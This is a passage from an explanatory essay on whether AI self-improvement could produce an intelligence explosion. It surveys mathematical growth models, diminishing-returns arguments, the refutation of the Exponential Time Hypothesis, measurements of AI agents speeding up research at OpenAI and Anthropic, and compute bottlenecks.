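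Each improvement is harder than the last partly because human researchers can learn only so much in a lifetime. Even Thorstad, who thinks an intelligence explosion unlikely, accepts that machines excel at maintaining large stocks of knowledge. Engineers have also built capable AI without understanding how the mind works. But machines would not remove the other cause, which is that any sensible researcher makes the easy discoveries first.

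### Naam's calculation

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by Gwern, quotes the writer Ramez Naam's attempt to quantify the slowdown. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, then an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a machine only 70% as intelligent as itself.

Naam's figure follows if a team of ability 1 can just manage to design an AI of ability 1. An AI of ability 2 does twice the work, so it can manage a design of difficulty 2. The new AI's ability is the square root of that difficulty, about 1.41, which is 70% of the ability of the AI that designed it.

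But the team in the example has already built a machine of ability 2, which has a difficulty of 4 by the same rule. An AI that does twice the team's work can therefore manage a difficulty of 8, so it can build a successor with an ability of about 2.83, 41% higher than its own. The next two machines reach 3.36 and 3.67, and the series approaches 4.

Naam's follow-up post starts from a designer of ability 1 that can create a machine of ability 2. He reports that if difficulty rises faster than intelligence, the abilities of successive machines almost always level off. This is a better argument than the 70% figure, but a machine four times as able as the team that built the first one would still be remarkable.

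The limit of 4 also depends on each machine starting from nothing, with the same time and the same computers. Engineers normally build on finished work. If each machine adds its work to all the work before it, under the same rule of difficulty, the abilities run 2, 3.5, 5.1, 6.8 and so on, rising by a little under 2 each time with no limit.

Gwern points out that a machine would never have to design a successor worse than itself, since it could copy itself. It could also use more computers, whereas Naam's calculation holds their number fixed. Naam concludes that the machines fail to reach "escape velocity". Gwern regards this standard as a straw man because Good and Vinge never required intelligence to increase forever.

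### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, looked for diminishing returns in the history of computer chess. In a January 2018 post for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, he plotted the ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years. The ratings rose in nearly a straight line, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace.

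Felten suggests that designing machines may be like playing chess. If so, the speed at which an AI improves would depend on the logarithm of its intelligence. Each thousandfold increase in intelligence would add the same amount to that speed. Intelligence at time *T* would then grow roughly as *T* log *T*, only slightly faster than a straight line. He finds it very plausible that machine design works this way, but does not claim to know it.

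Some readers objected that a straight line in chess ratings is really exponential growth. Chess uses the Elo system, in which a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64%. Felten accepts in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that raising a fixed number to the power of each rating would give an equally accurate system, on which progress would look exponential. He prefers Elo because chess officials chose it and use it to divide players into classes that each span the same number of points.

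Ord disagrees in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds between them. At Felten's historical rate of 50 points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent improve by about a third every year. The same progress is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in strength, and both descriptions are equally true of chess.

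General measures of AI have the same problem. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares two graphs of the same recent progress. One shows an index that combines many tests, which rises in a gentle straight line. The other shows the evaluation group METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. It rises exponentially or faster. If time horizon were proportional to ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

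A more serious limitation of Felten's data is that they contain no feedback, because a chess program's rating has no effect on how fast people write chess programs. An intelligence explosion depends on whether a better machine speeds up work on the next one, and a graph of chess ratings cannot show this, whatever its scale.

Chess also has a maximum, since nobody can play better than perfectly. Felten cites Ken Regan's estimate that perfect play would have a rating of around 3600, and Felten expected progress to flatten within a few years. AI could reach similar limits in other fields. But 3600 is more than 700 points above the best rating any person has achieved, so the limit in chess is well beyond human ability.

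### The proportionality thesis

Good's argument works only if each machine improves on the last by enough to design the next improvement. Chalmers meets this condition with his *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its maker can always design one that is another 10% more intelligent, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 73 generations.

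Thorstad objects that Chalmers supports this thesis with a single example. Chalmers observes that Alan Turing was not vastly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer, and an average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It may show that the thesis held then, but an explosion requires it to hold through many generations. He adds that Chalmers shifts from discussing intelligence to discussing skill in design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers.

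These objections seem right, so the thesis is unproven. Thorstad also thinks it is probably false, because research in many fields has become less productive. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than 40 drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, but crop yields grew more slowly.

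Thorstad's most relevant evidence concerns computer chips. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Economists found that the industry kept up this pace from 1971 to 2014 only by increasing its research effort, because the productivity of that research fell 18-fold. Thorstad also doubts that better chips make computers proportionally more intelligent. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion to hardware has to explain in what sense computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

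The chip figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 improved chips about three-million-fold, and the industry achieved this with only 18 times the effort. If programs running on a fixed number of those chips had done the research, and their output had risen in proportion to the chips' capacity, that output would have grown three-million-fold and the doublings would have come faster and faster.

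Thorstad would deny that research output rises in proportion to computing, but the doublings would not have required it to. Output that grew only as the fifth root of chip capacity would have been enough to keep them on schedule, since the fifth root of three million is about 20. As in Chollet's account of science, falling productivity prevents acceleration only if it falls faster than the researchers improve.

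This calculation describes a hypothetical past. Real chip research also needs factories and experiments, which programs cannot supply through computation alone, and transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom. The calculation shows that the evidence Thorstad cites is compatible with an explosion, not that one will happen.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky uses "returns on cognitive reinvestment" to mean the extra thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He regards past research as a poor guide to these returns because the researchers' brains stayed the same while their problems got harder. His evidence includes human evolution, in which our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years, although brain tissue uses a lot of energy. If larger brains had quickly stopped being worth the extra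 energy, natural selection would have stopped enlarging them.

Gwern makes a related point with neuron counts. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, and a person 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern doubts that intelligence rises in proportion, so animals probably face diminishing returns, but the last increase still produced a species that has transformed the Earth.

Evolution is weak evidence about AI research, though. Natural selection favors animals that have more offspring, and a larger brain may have helped mainly in competition with rivals whose brains were also growing. The fossils suggest that returns did not collapse between apes and people, but they provide little evidence about the returns above human level.

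### Growth equations

The equation that Ord uses to distinguish an explosion from compound interest covers many of these possibilities. In its simplest form it is:

dI/dt = I^k

Here *I* is the machine's ability, dI/dt is how fast it improves, and *k*, which Ord calls *r*, describes the returns. If *k* is 1, ability grows like compound interest. If *k* is ½, ability has to quadruple before the speed of improvement doubles. The table starts from an ability of 1, and the unit of time is how long ability would take to double if it kept improving at its starting speed.

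| k | Ability at time t | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach 1,000,000 | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 999 | 999,999 | Never |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 61 | 1,998 | Never |
| 1 | e^t | 6.9 | 13.8 | Never |
| 1.1 | 1/(1 − t/10)^10 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |

The time needed to reach infinite ability is the sum of the times taken by each small increase. When ability is I, an increase of dI takes a time of dI/I^k. If *k* is above 1, these times shrink fast enough that the total from I = 1 to infinity is 1/(k − 1). If *k* is 1 or less, the total is infinite, so ability stays finite at every date.

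Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, give a more general version. If ability starts at I₀ and always grows at a rate of at least *a* × I^k, with *k* above 1, it becomes infinite no later than

T = I₀^(1−k) ÷ (a(k − 1))

For example, if I₀ is 1, *k* is 1.5 and *a* is 0.1 per year, the latest date is 20 years away.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a *k* of 2 by assuming that a machine's research effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, and that each unit of improvement becomes easier in the same proportion. He justified the second assumption by supposing that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, as the chip industry's figures show. Without the second assumption, Bostrom's model gives exponential growth at most, and less if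 improvements get harder.

Ord describes a model from economics that separates the two effects:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*A* is the efficiency of the AI's software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and lower if they get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI programs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, *L* rises in proportion to *A*. The equation then reduces to the simpler one with *k* = 1 + λ − β, and growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β. The same model gives a β about a fifth of λ for the chip industry.

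Ord notes that such a model describes an explosion in the *amount* of AI labour, because *A* measures efficiency. A company that could cheaply run a billion copies of a mediocre researcher would not necessarily have a brilliant researcher.

The table also shows that growth can be fast and still remain finite. With the year as the unit of time, a *k* of 1 gives a thousandfold increase in ability in seven years but never reaches infinity. A *k* of 1.1, which does reach infinity, takes five years to give the same increase. Someone with only rough measurements of ability from the first few years could easily confuse the two cases.

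### The time each generation takes

These equations treat improvement as continuous, but an AI company has to build and train a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time*, and shows that it matters more to a finite-time singularity than the size of the improvements.

When *k* is 2 and ability starts at 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at time 1. If improvement instead arrives in steps, with each generation adding the square of its current ability, the abilities after the first five steps are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Ability is finite after every step, and if every step takes the same time, it is finite at every date. No rule for the size of the steps can change this, because a finite number of finite gains cannot add up to infinity.

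Infinity therefore requires infinitely many generations within a finite time. Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a definite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, added together, come to a finite total.
2. The gains, added together, come to infinity.

Generation times that halve each round, as in Solomonoff's example, satisfy the first condition. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, although they also shrink towards zero. The second condition is easy to meet. Yampolskiy's harmonic series meets it even though its gains keep shrinking.

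Ord illustrates this with two imaginary machines. The *n*th generation of the first machine takes a time of 1/n and multiplies its ability, *A*, by 2^A. The *n*th generation of the second takes 1/n^1.01, which is slightly shorter, and adds only 1/n to its ability. Only the second machine's ability ever becomes infinite.

The example also shows how little reaching infinity may matter, since the machine without a singularity is the more worrying one. If both machines start at 1, the first machine's ability is a number more than 600 digits long after four generations, at about time 2.1, while the second's is about 3. The second machine's ability becomes infinite at about time 100.6, but one unit of time earlier it is still only about 460.

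Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite the software tools around a fixed model in seconds, but he expects this kind of loop to run out of improvements quickly unless the model changes too. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades.

Growth faster than exponential but never infinite is then the likelier form of an explosion. In the continuous equations it is a rare case. Ord's example is growth at a rate of *A* × log *A*, which solves to

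A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

Starting from 2, ability is about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. Ordinary exponential growth from 2 would reach only 40 by time 3. Kurzweil preferred this equation to ones that reach infinity because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge. Once Ord accounts for the generation time, improvements that grow more than proportionately normally produce such growth without a special equation.

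Ord sketches how an intelligence explosion might go. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards machine speed and growth accelerates. When the generation time cannot fall further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, and eventually levels off. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times.

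His results also limit what anyone can learn from measurements of growth. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would stay finite forever, even though the growth looks like an approach to infinity. Whether ability becomes infinite depends on its whole future path, so no finite stretch of data can settle the question without further assumptions. Safety doesn't depend on the answer, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, the world would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

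Asking whether improvement becomes infinite is useful because the answer usually does not depend on the scale. If a chess program's strength became infinite on some date, its Elo rating would too. But some scales can reach infinity for trivial reasons. A machine's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes, and Ord warns that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on one sort of task but would not mean unlimited intelligence.

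### Ruling out infinity from power and bandwidth

Jafari and colleagues look for conditions that would rule out infinite growth and that a company could check from its own records. Their central inequality is:

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × s

The service rate, *s*, is how fast the equipment can process information for learning. The power supply, memory bandwidth or input/output bandwidth sets this rate, whichever is most limiting. The function Φ describes how much the machine's current ability multiplies the benefit of that processing.

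The power limit is calculated from a data centre's electricity supply, its cooling and the Landauer bound. If *s* has a fixed maximum and Φ grows at most in proportion to ability, ability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

Both parts of this condition are necessary. If Φ were the square of ability, the inequality would allow growth to infinity on a constant power supply, because each unit of processing would become more valuable without limit. Physical limits on equipment therefore rule out a singularity only when combined with an assumption about returns, and skeptics and believers disagree about that assumption. The condition also permits exponential growth at any speed, so a company that met it could still progress very rapidly.

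Another problem with the framework is that ability cannot become infinite on the scale Jafari and colleagues propose, so a useful test for infinite growth would need a different scale. Theirs measures how far a model's errors on a set of tests have fallen towards the lowest possible level. Ability rises by one unit each time the ratio of the model's error to that minimum falls by a factor of about 2.7, so a model with three times the minimum error could gain only about 1.1 units before reaching the minimum.

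Jafari and colleagues suggest capping a data centre's power, slowing its computers, or requiring a model to pass an evaluation before its developers continue. Any of these could limit the speed of progress if the developers applied it, whether or not that progress would ever become infinite.

### Hard problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer science offers another reason to expect steeply diminishing returns. Walsh writes that even exponential improvements in machines cannot overcome the difficulty of some problems. A standard example is *3-SAT*, which asks whether any choice of "true" or "false" for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which mentions at most three variables. A condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". Trying every choice for *n* variables means checking up to 2^n combinations, so each extra variable doubles the work.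 A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more variables this way in the same time.

If designing a mind were like this, a huge increase in computing would bring only a small increase in ability. Gwern disputes each assumption behind this argument. The most important is that intelligent machines need exact answers to the hardest cases. A courier company does not need the shortest possible route, and by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.05% of the shortest. Naam's own example was protein folding, which is intractable to calculate exactly. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, by learning from known examples instead of simulating the physics.

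The argument also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882 with a 2016 chess program rated 3358. The program should win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can accumulate in the same way in business or war.

Walsh accepts that programs often do well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. He maintains that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some problems, even approximately. That is probably true, but people cannot solve those problems either, and an intelligence explosion only requires machines to surpass people.

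Until October 2026, people making this argument could at least cite a widely held belief about 3-SAT, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. Known algorithms were faster than trying every choice, and each extra variable multiplied their work by about 1.3 instead of 2. Under the hypothesis, this multiplier could never fall all the way to 1.

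On 25 October, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) asked on their computational complexity blog when it is plausible that a result is optimal. The next day OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Aaronson gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), so each extra variable multiplies the running time by a factor that approaches 1 as the problem grows. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another refutation a day later, found by an internal Claude model and written in Lean. That algorithm also counts how many choices satisfy the conditions.

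Neither result gives engineers a faster way to solve ordinary problems. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every choice unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. Popular AI (2026) also notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not provide a practical shortcut for every difficult problem.

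The loss to the theory of hard problems is much larger. Researchers had proved many results showing that, if the hypothesis is true, algorithms for other problems cannot be faster than a certain limit. Other results relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which fails as well. As Szeider notes, if the refutation is correct, all these results start from a false assumption. The other problems may still be as hard as people thought, but these proofs no longer give any reason to think so, and a skeptic cannot use them to show that improving AI is exponentially hard.

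The refutation also counts against Thorstad's suggestion that computer scientists have worked on algorithms for so long that they may already be close to the best possible ones. They had studied 3-SAT for half a century when an AI found an algorithm that most of them believed impossible. This is only one example, and the algorithm has no practical use so far, but it shows that long study is weak evidence that little remains to be found.

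The best-known open question about hard problems is whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size *n*, such as *n*². NP is the class whose solutions a computer can *check* that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, and if it is also in P, then so is everything else in NP. The new algorithms do not settle the question, because their running times still grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. Most computer scientists have long believed that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

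If someone did prove it, no program could solve every case of 3-SAT quickly and exactly. A skeptic would still have to show that building a better AI requires such a program, and nobody has. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that to defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than ours. In chess, for example, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981, without relying on any unproven hypothesis, that perfect play on boards of every size takes exponential time. But a computer beat the world champion on the ordinary board in 1997.

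## What AI research shows so far

AI companies now use their models to help develop the next ones, so researchers can measure some of what people could only assume in earlier arguments. The measurements are mainly relevant to two of the five claims about the singularity: that machines can help build better successors, and that the process accelerates.

AI progress can speed up without a feedback loop. If a new tool makes AI research twice as fast, progress runs at twice the old pace and stays there. A feedback loop exists only if the resulting better models make research faster again, and their successors make it faster still. As in Burtsev's model, extra money and chips can also speed up research without strengthening the feedback. An upward bend in a graph of AI ability is therefore evidence of acceleration, but it is evidence of an intelligence explosion only if AI itself is causing the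 bend.

### AI agents at work in OpenAI

OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* describes how much the company's researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by writing and running code. In mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Until June, they had run for less time in total than the people had worked. These figures measure how long the agents ran, not what they achieved, so a night spent on a bad idea also counts.

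OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (November 2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

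The percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers pick tasks that suit agents, the figures exaggerate how much of the whole job agents could do. But researchers also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement. Automatic judging can also overstate agents' success. A March 2026 update in METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written code changes that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

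Agents' uneven success across tasks limits how much they can speed up research. Suppose that researchers spend half their time monitoring training runs and half writing serving code, that agents take over 79% of the monitoring and 25% of the coding, and that failed attempts waste no time. People would still have to do 48% of the original work, so research would go about twice as fast. Even if agents did all the monitoring, research would go only about 2.7 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck in practice.

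These results are good evidence that machines can help build better successors, but much weaker evidence that the process can continue without people. In the six months before September, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI believes it has built an "automated research intern" and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A few systems already run with less help, but on much narrower problems than a company's whole research programme. For example, A-Evolve-Training improved a model for several weeks with no person involved.

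Anthropic has reported that its staff add eight times as much code per day to its shared software as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues in one of the *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain depends heavily on how much code contributes to a researcher's output. In a simple model where output rises as the cube root of the amount of code, eight times as much code doubles output. If output rises only as the tenth root, because ideas and experiments matter far more, the gain is 23%. Neither figure measures how much faster the company as a whole progresses, since its researchers may all be waiting for the same computers.

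METR also tried to assess the overall effect from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations who had seen it were very unsure how to put it together, so the uncertainty is not just a result of secrecy. In the spring, the writer Benjamin Todd had concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

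### The fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns to predict a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. Its *loss* measures how badly it then predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over each word or part of a word, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what actually came next. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Its *perplexity*, *e* raised to the power of the loss, is 4, as if it were always choosing between four equally likely options.

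Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for models the company had trained since GPT-3.5. He considers better prediction the key to understanding progress in AI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for 13 models that OpenAI had tested on the same sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the break and about 14% a year after it.

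Six months at the new rate lower the loss as much as three and a half years did at the old one. By contrast, standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing and data used in training, predict shrinking gains if computing grows at a steady rate. The data are therefore striking evidence that progress accelerates, although they come from one company and one kind of text, and cover less than a year since the rate changed.

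They do not show what caused the acceleration. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that does not depend on AI speeding up its own development. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers kept making discoveries at an ordinary pace, but many of those discoveries first appeared in a finished model at the same time. OpenAI then had a lot of unused computing power to train bigger models quickly.

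A backlog would also make research in the earlier years look slower than it was, because the models of those years did not contain all the progress researchers had made. The two lines could then exaggerate the change in the pace of research. If gw is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare computing power. It should stay fast or speed up further if feedback from AI is the cause, so the next few models should help tell the two explanations apart.

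Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of AI capability stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss departed from its trend. In a note on 5 December, METR researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer. A model might predict text much better without gaining as much from thinking for longer. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviewed the note less thoroughly than its main research.

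Ability can also rise while loss stays the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about equal pretraining losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Pretraining loss does not reflect this stage, so it cannot measure the whole process that an intelligence explosion would have to speed up.

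Reinforcement learning may also explain an earlier acceleration. The research group Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress continued at a steady rate on the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such tasks.

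In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. If coding agents had caused Anthropic's speedup, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses them, to have sped up again. Instead, each company's progress seems to have doubled in speed once and then continued in a roughly straight line, as it would if both had adopted the same new training method, with Anthropic adopting it later.

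A single doubling in speed is acceleration, but self-reinforcing growth should keep accelerating. A one-time increase looks the same as self-reinforcing growth at first, and the data are too sparse to rule out a second increase that has only just begun. As Ord showed, no data of this kind could establish that growth will become infinite in a finite time.

### Better algorithms or bigger computers

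AI researchers can improve algorithms more easily than they can build chip factories. Automating research could therefore speed up progress considerably if most of it has come from better algorithms, but would matter less if most has come from bigger computers.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of improvement in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. This supports the claim that AI progress can accelerate, because developers can make large gains without ever larger training runs. But Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, so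 a company may need a great deal of computing power to find more efficient ones.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on an estimate that more computing produced 54% of the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, and that better algorithms produced the other 46%. At the growth rate the paper uses, the time horizon doubles about every four months. Without growth in computing, the same estimate implies a doubling about every nine months. If outside estimates of AI companies' computing use are too high, studies that rely on them may also overstate computing's contribution.

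The term "better algorithms" usually covers better data too. Patel and Han (2026) measured the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using combinations from different years. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the figure Kaplan gives, and some improvements may matter only in much larger models.

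If the result holds at full scale, it matters for the claim that machines can keep improving without people. Part of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web, which nobody can repeat indefinitely. Another part came from choosing and cleaning the text, which AI can do. Some of the efficiency gains therefore came from a supply of human writing that may run short, rather than from better programs.

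### Whether researchers can replace computers

A company could soon run far more AI researchers than it employs human ones. But the AI researchers would need computers to test their ideas, and if computers were scarce, many would have to wait. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether research labour can substitute for computing power. They consider a "software-only" explosion, in which the number of chips stays fixed and AI improves only through better algorithms.

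Their model combines computing for research, *K*, and labour, *L*, into a single measure of research effort. If the two have equal weight, the formula is:

effort = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, describes how easily computers and labour can replace each other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table starts with one unit of each and then adds labour but no computers.

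| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, labour and computing are *complements*, like drivers and lorries, and no amount of labour can raise research effort above a ceiling. A software-only explosion can then happen only if discoveries get easier as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion. When σ is above 1, labour and computing are *substitutes*, and effort can grow without limit. A software-only explosion is then possible if extra research effort speeds progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it, which is the same condition that Ord derives.

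A ceiling on effort can be high. If σ is ½ but computing has a weight of a tenth, unlimited labour would raise effort tenfold. AI research could then fit a decade's worth of effort into a year without becoming explosive in Whitfill and Wu's sense.

They estimate σ from what companies bought when prices changed. If wages double relative to the price of computing, and a company responds by using four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. Their data are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. This gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and computing strong substitutes.

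The other version of the model counts experiments instead of raw computing. Researchers often need to test whether an idea works in an AI model about as large as the best current ones, and those AI models keep growing. If the price of computing halves while the largest AI models come to need ten times as much of it, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Measured this way, companies were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even as experiments became more expensive relative to labour, which suggests that labour could not replace them. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

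The same data on purchases therefore give two opposite answers, and which one is right depends on whether research needs full-size experiments. The data cannot settle this because Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing in most cases. They assumed instead that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training. This assumption fixes the ratio between research computing and the size of the largest models, and they warn that it could make the estimate based on experiments badly wrong.

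The estimate based on raw computing is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu write that labour and computing remained substitutes in every check of that version, but σ fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that published estimates range from perfect complements to substitutes, and uses 0.61 as its baseline. At that value, with labour and computing weighted equally, unlimited labour would raise research effort about threefold.

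Better researchers might also learn more from each experiment. If a test at a thousandth of full size gave an equally reliable answer, a company could run a thousand tests for the price of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to predict large-scale results from small experiments stays fixed, so AI researchers are no better at it than people. An AI that kept getting better at it would ease the bottleneck even in the version with complements. Yudkowsky expected this when he argued that fast-thinking researchers would choose smaller experiments, but nobody has yet measured how much improvement is possible.

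The question is hard to answer from one company's data. OpenAI's records show that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of agents grew, but the available computing power had also grown a great deal. If the growth in computing power caused most of the increase, extra agents might achieve little without more chips. In any case, a shortage of computing power counts against an explosion in software alone. Companies that keep adding chips could still accelerate, at a pace that depends partly on how fast factories can make them.

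### Google DeepMind's list of bottlenecks

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report first published in June and later revised, consider what might stop AI between human level and superintelligence. They define superintelligence by comparison with large organizations, not just with individuals. It could come from larger models, new methods, groups of cooperating AIs or recursive self-improvement, and they expect these to advance together. They list seven bottlenecks:

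| Bottleneck | How it could slow AI | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Companies run out of good human text | Simulations, practice on tasks, methods that learn from less |
| Money and materials | Spending, chips and energy cannot keep growing fast enough | Income from AI, greater efficiency |
| Present methods | Large neural networks lack something that intelligence needs | Additions to the present methods, or new ones |
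| Harder research | People make the easy discoveries first | More numerous and more capable AI researchers |
| Abstraction | Models that learn from human ideas cannot form new ones | Learning from the physical world, large groups of AIs |
| Evaluation | Nobody can test general ability above human level fast enough | AI that helps to write and run tests |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits on development | Competition between companies and countries |

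Only two of these, the limits of current methods and the trouble with abstraction, might stop a machine from reaching or passing human level. The others mainly concern how fast AI can progress and for how long.

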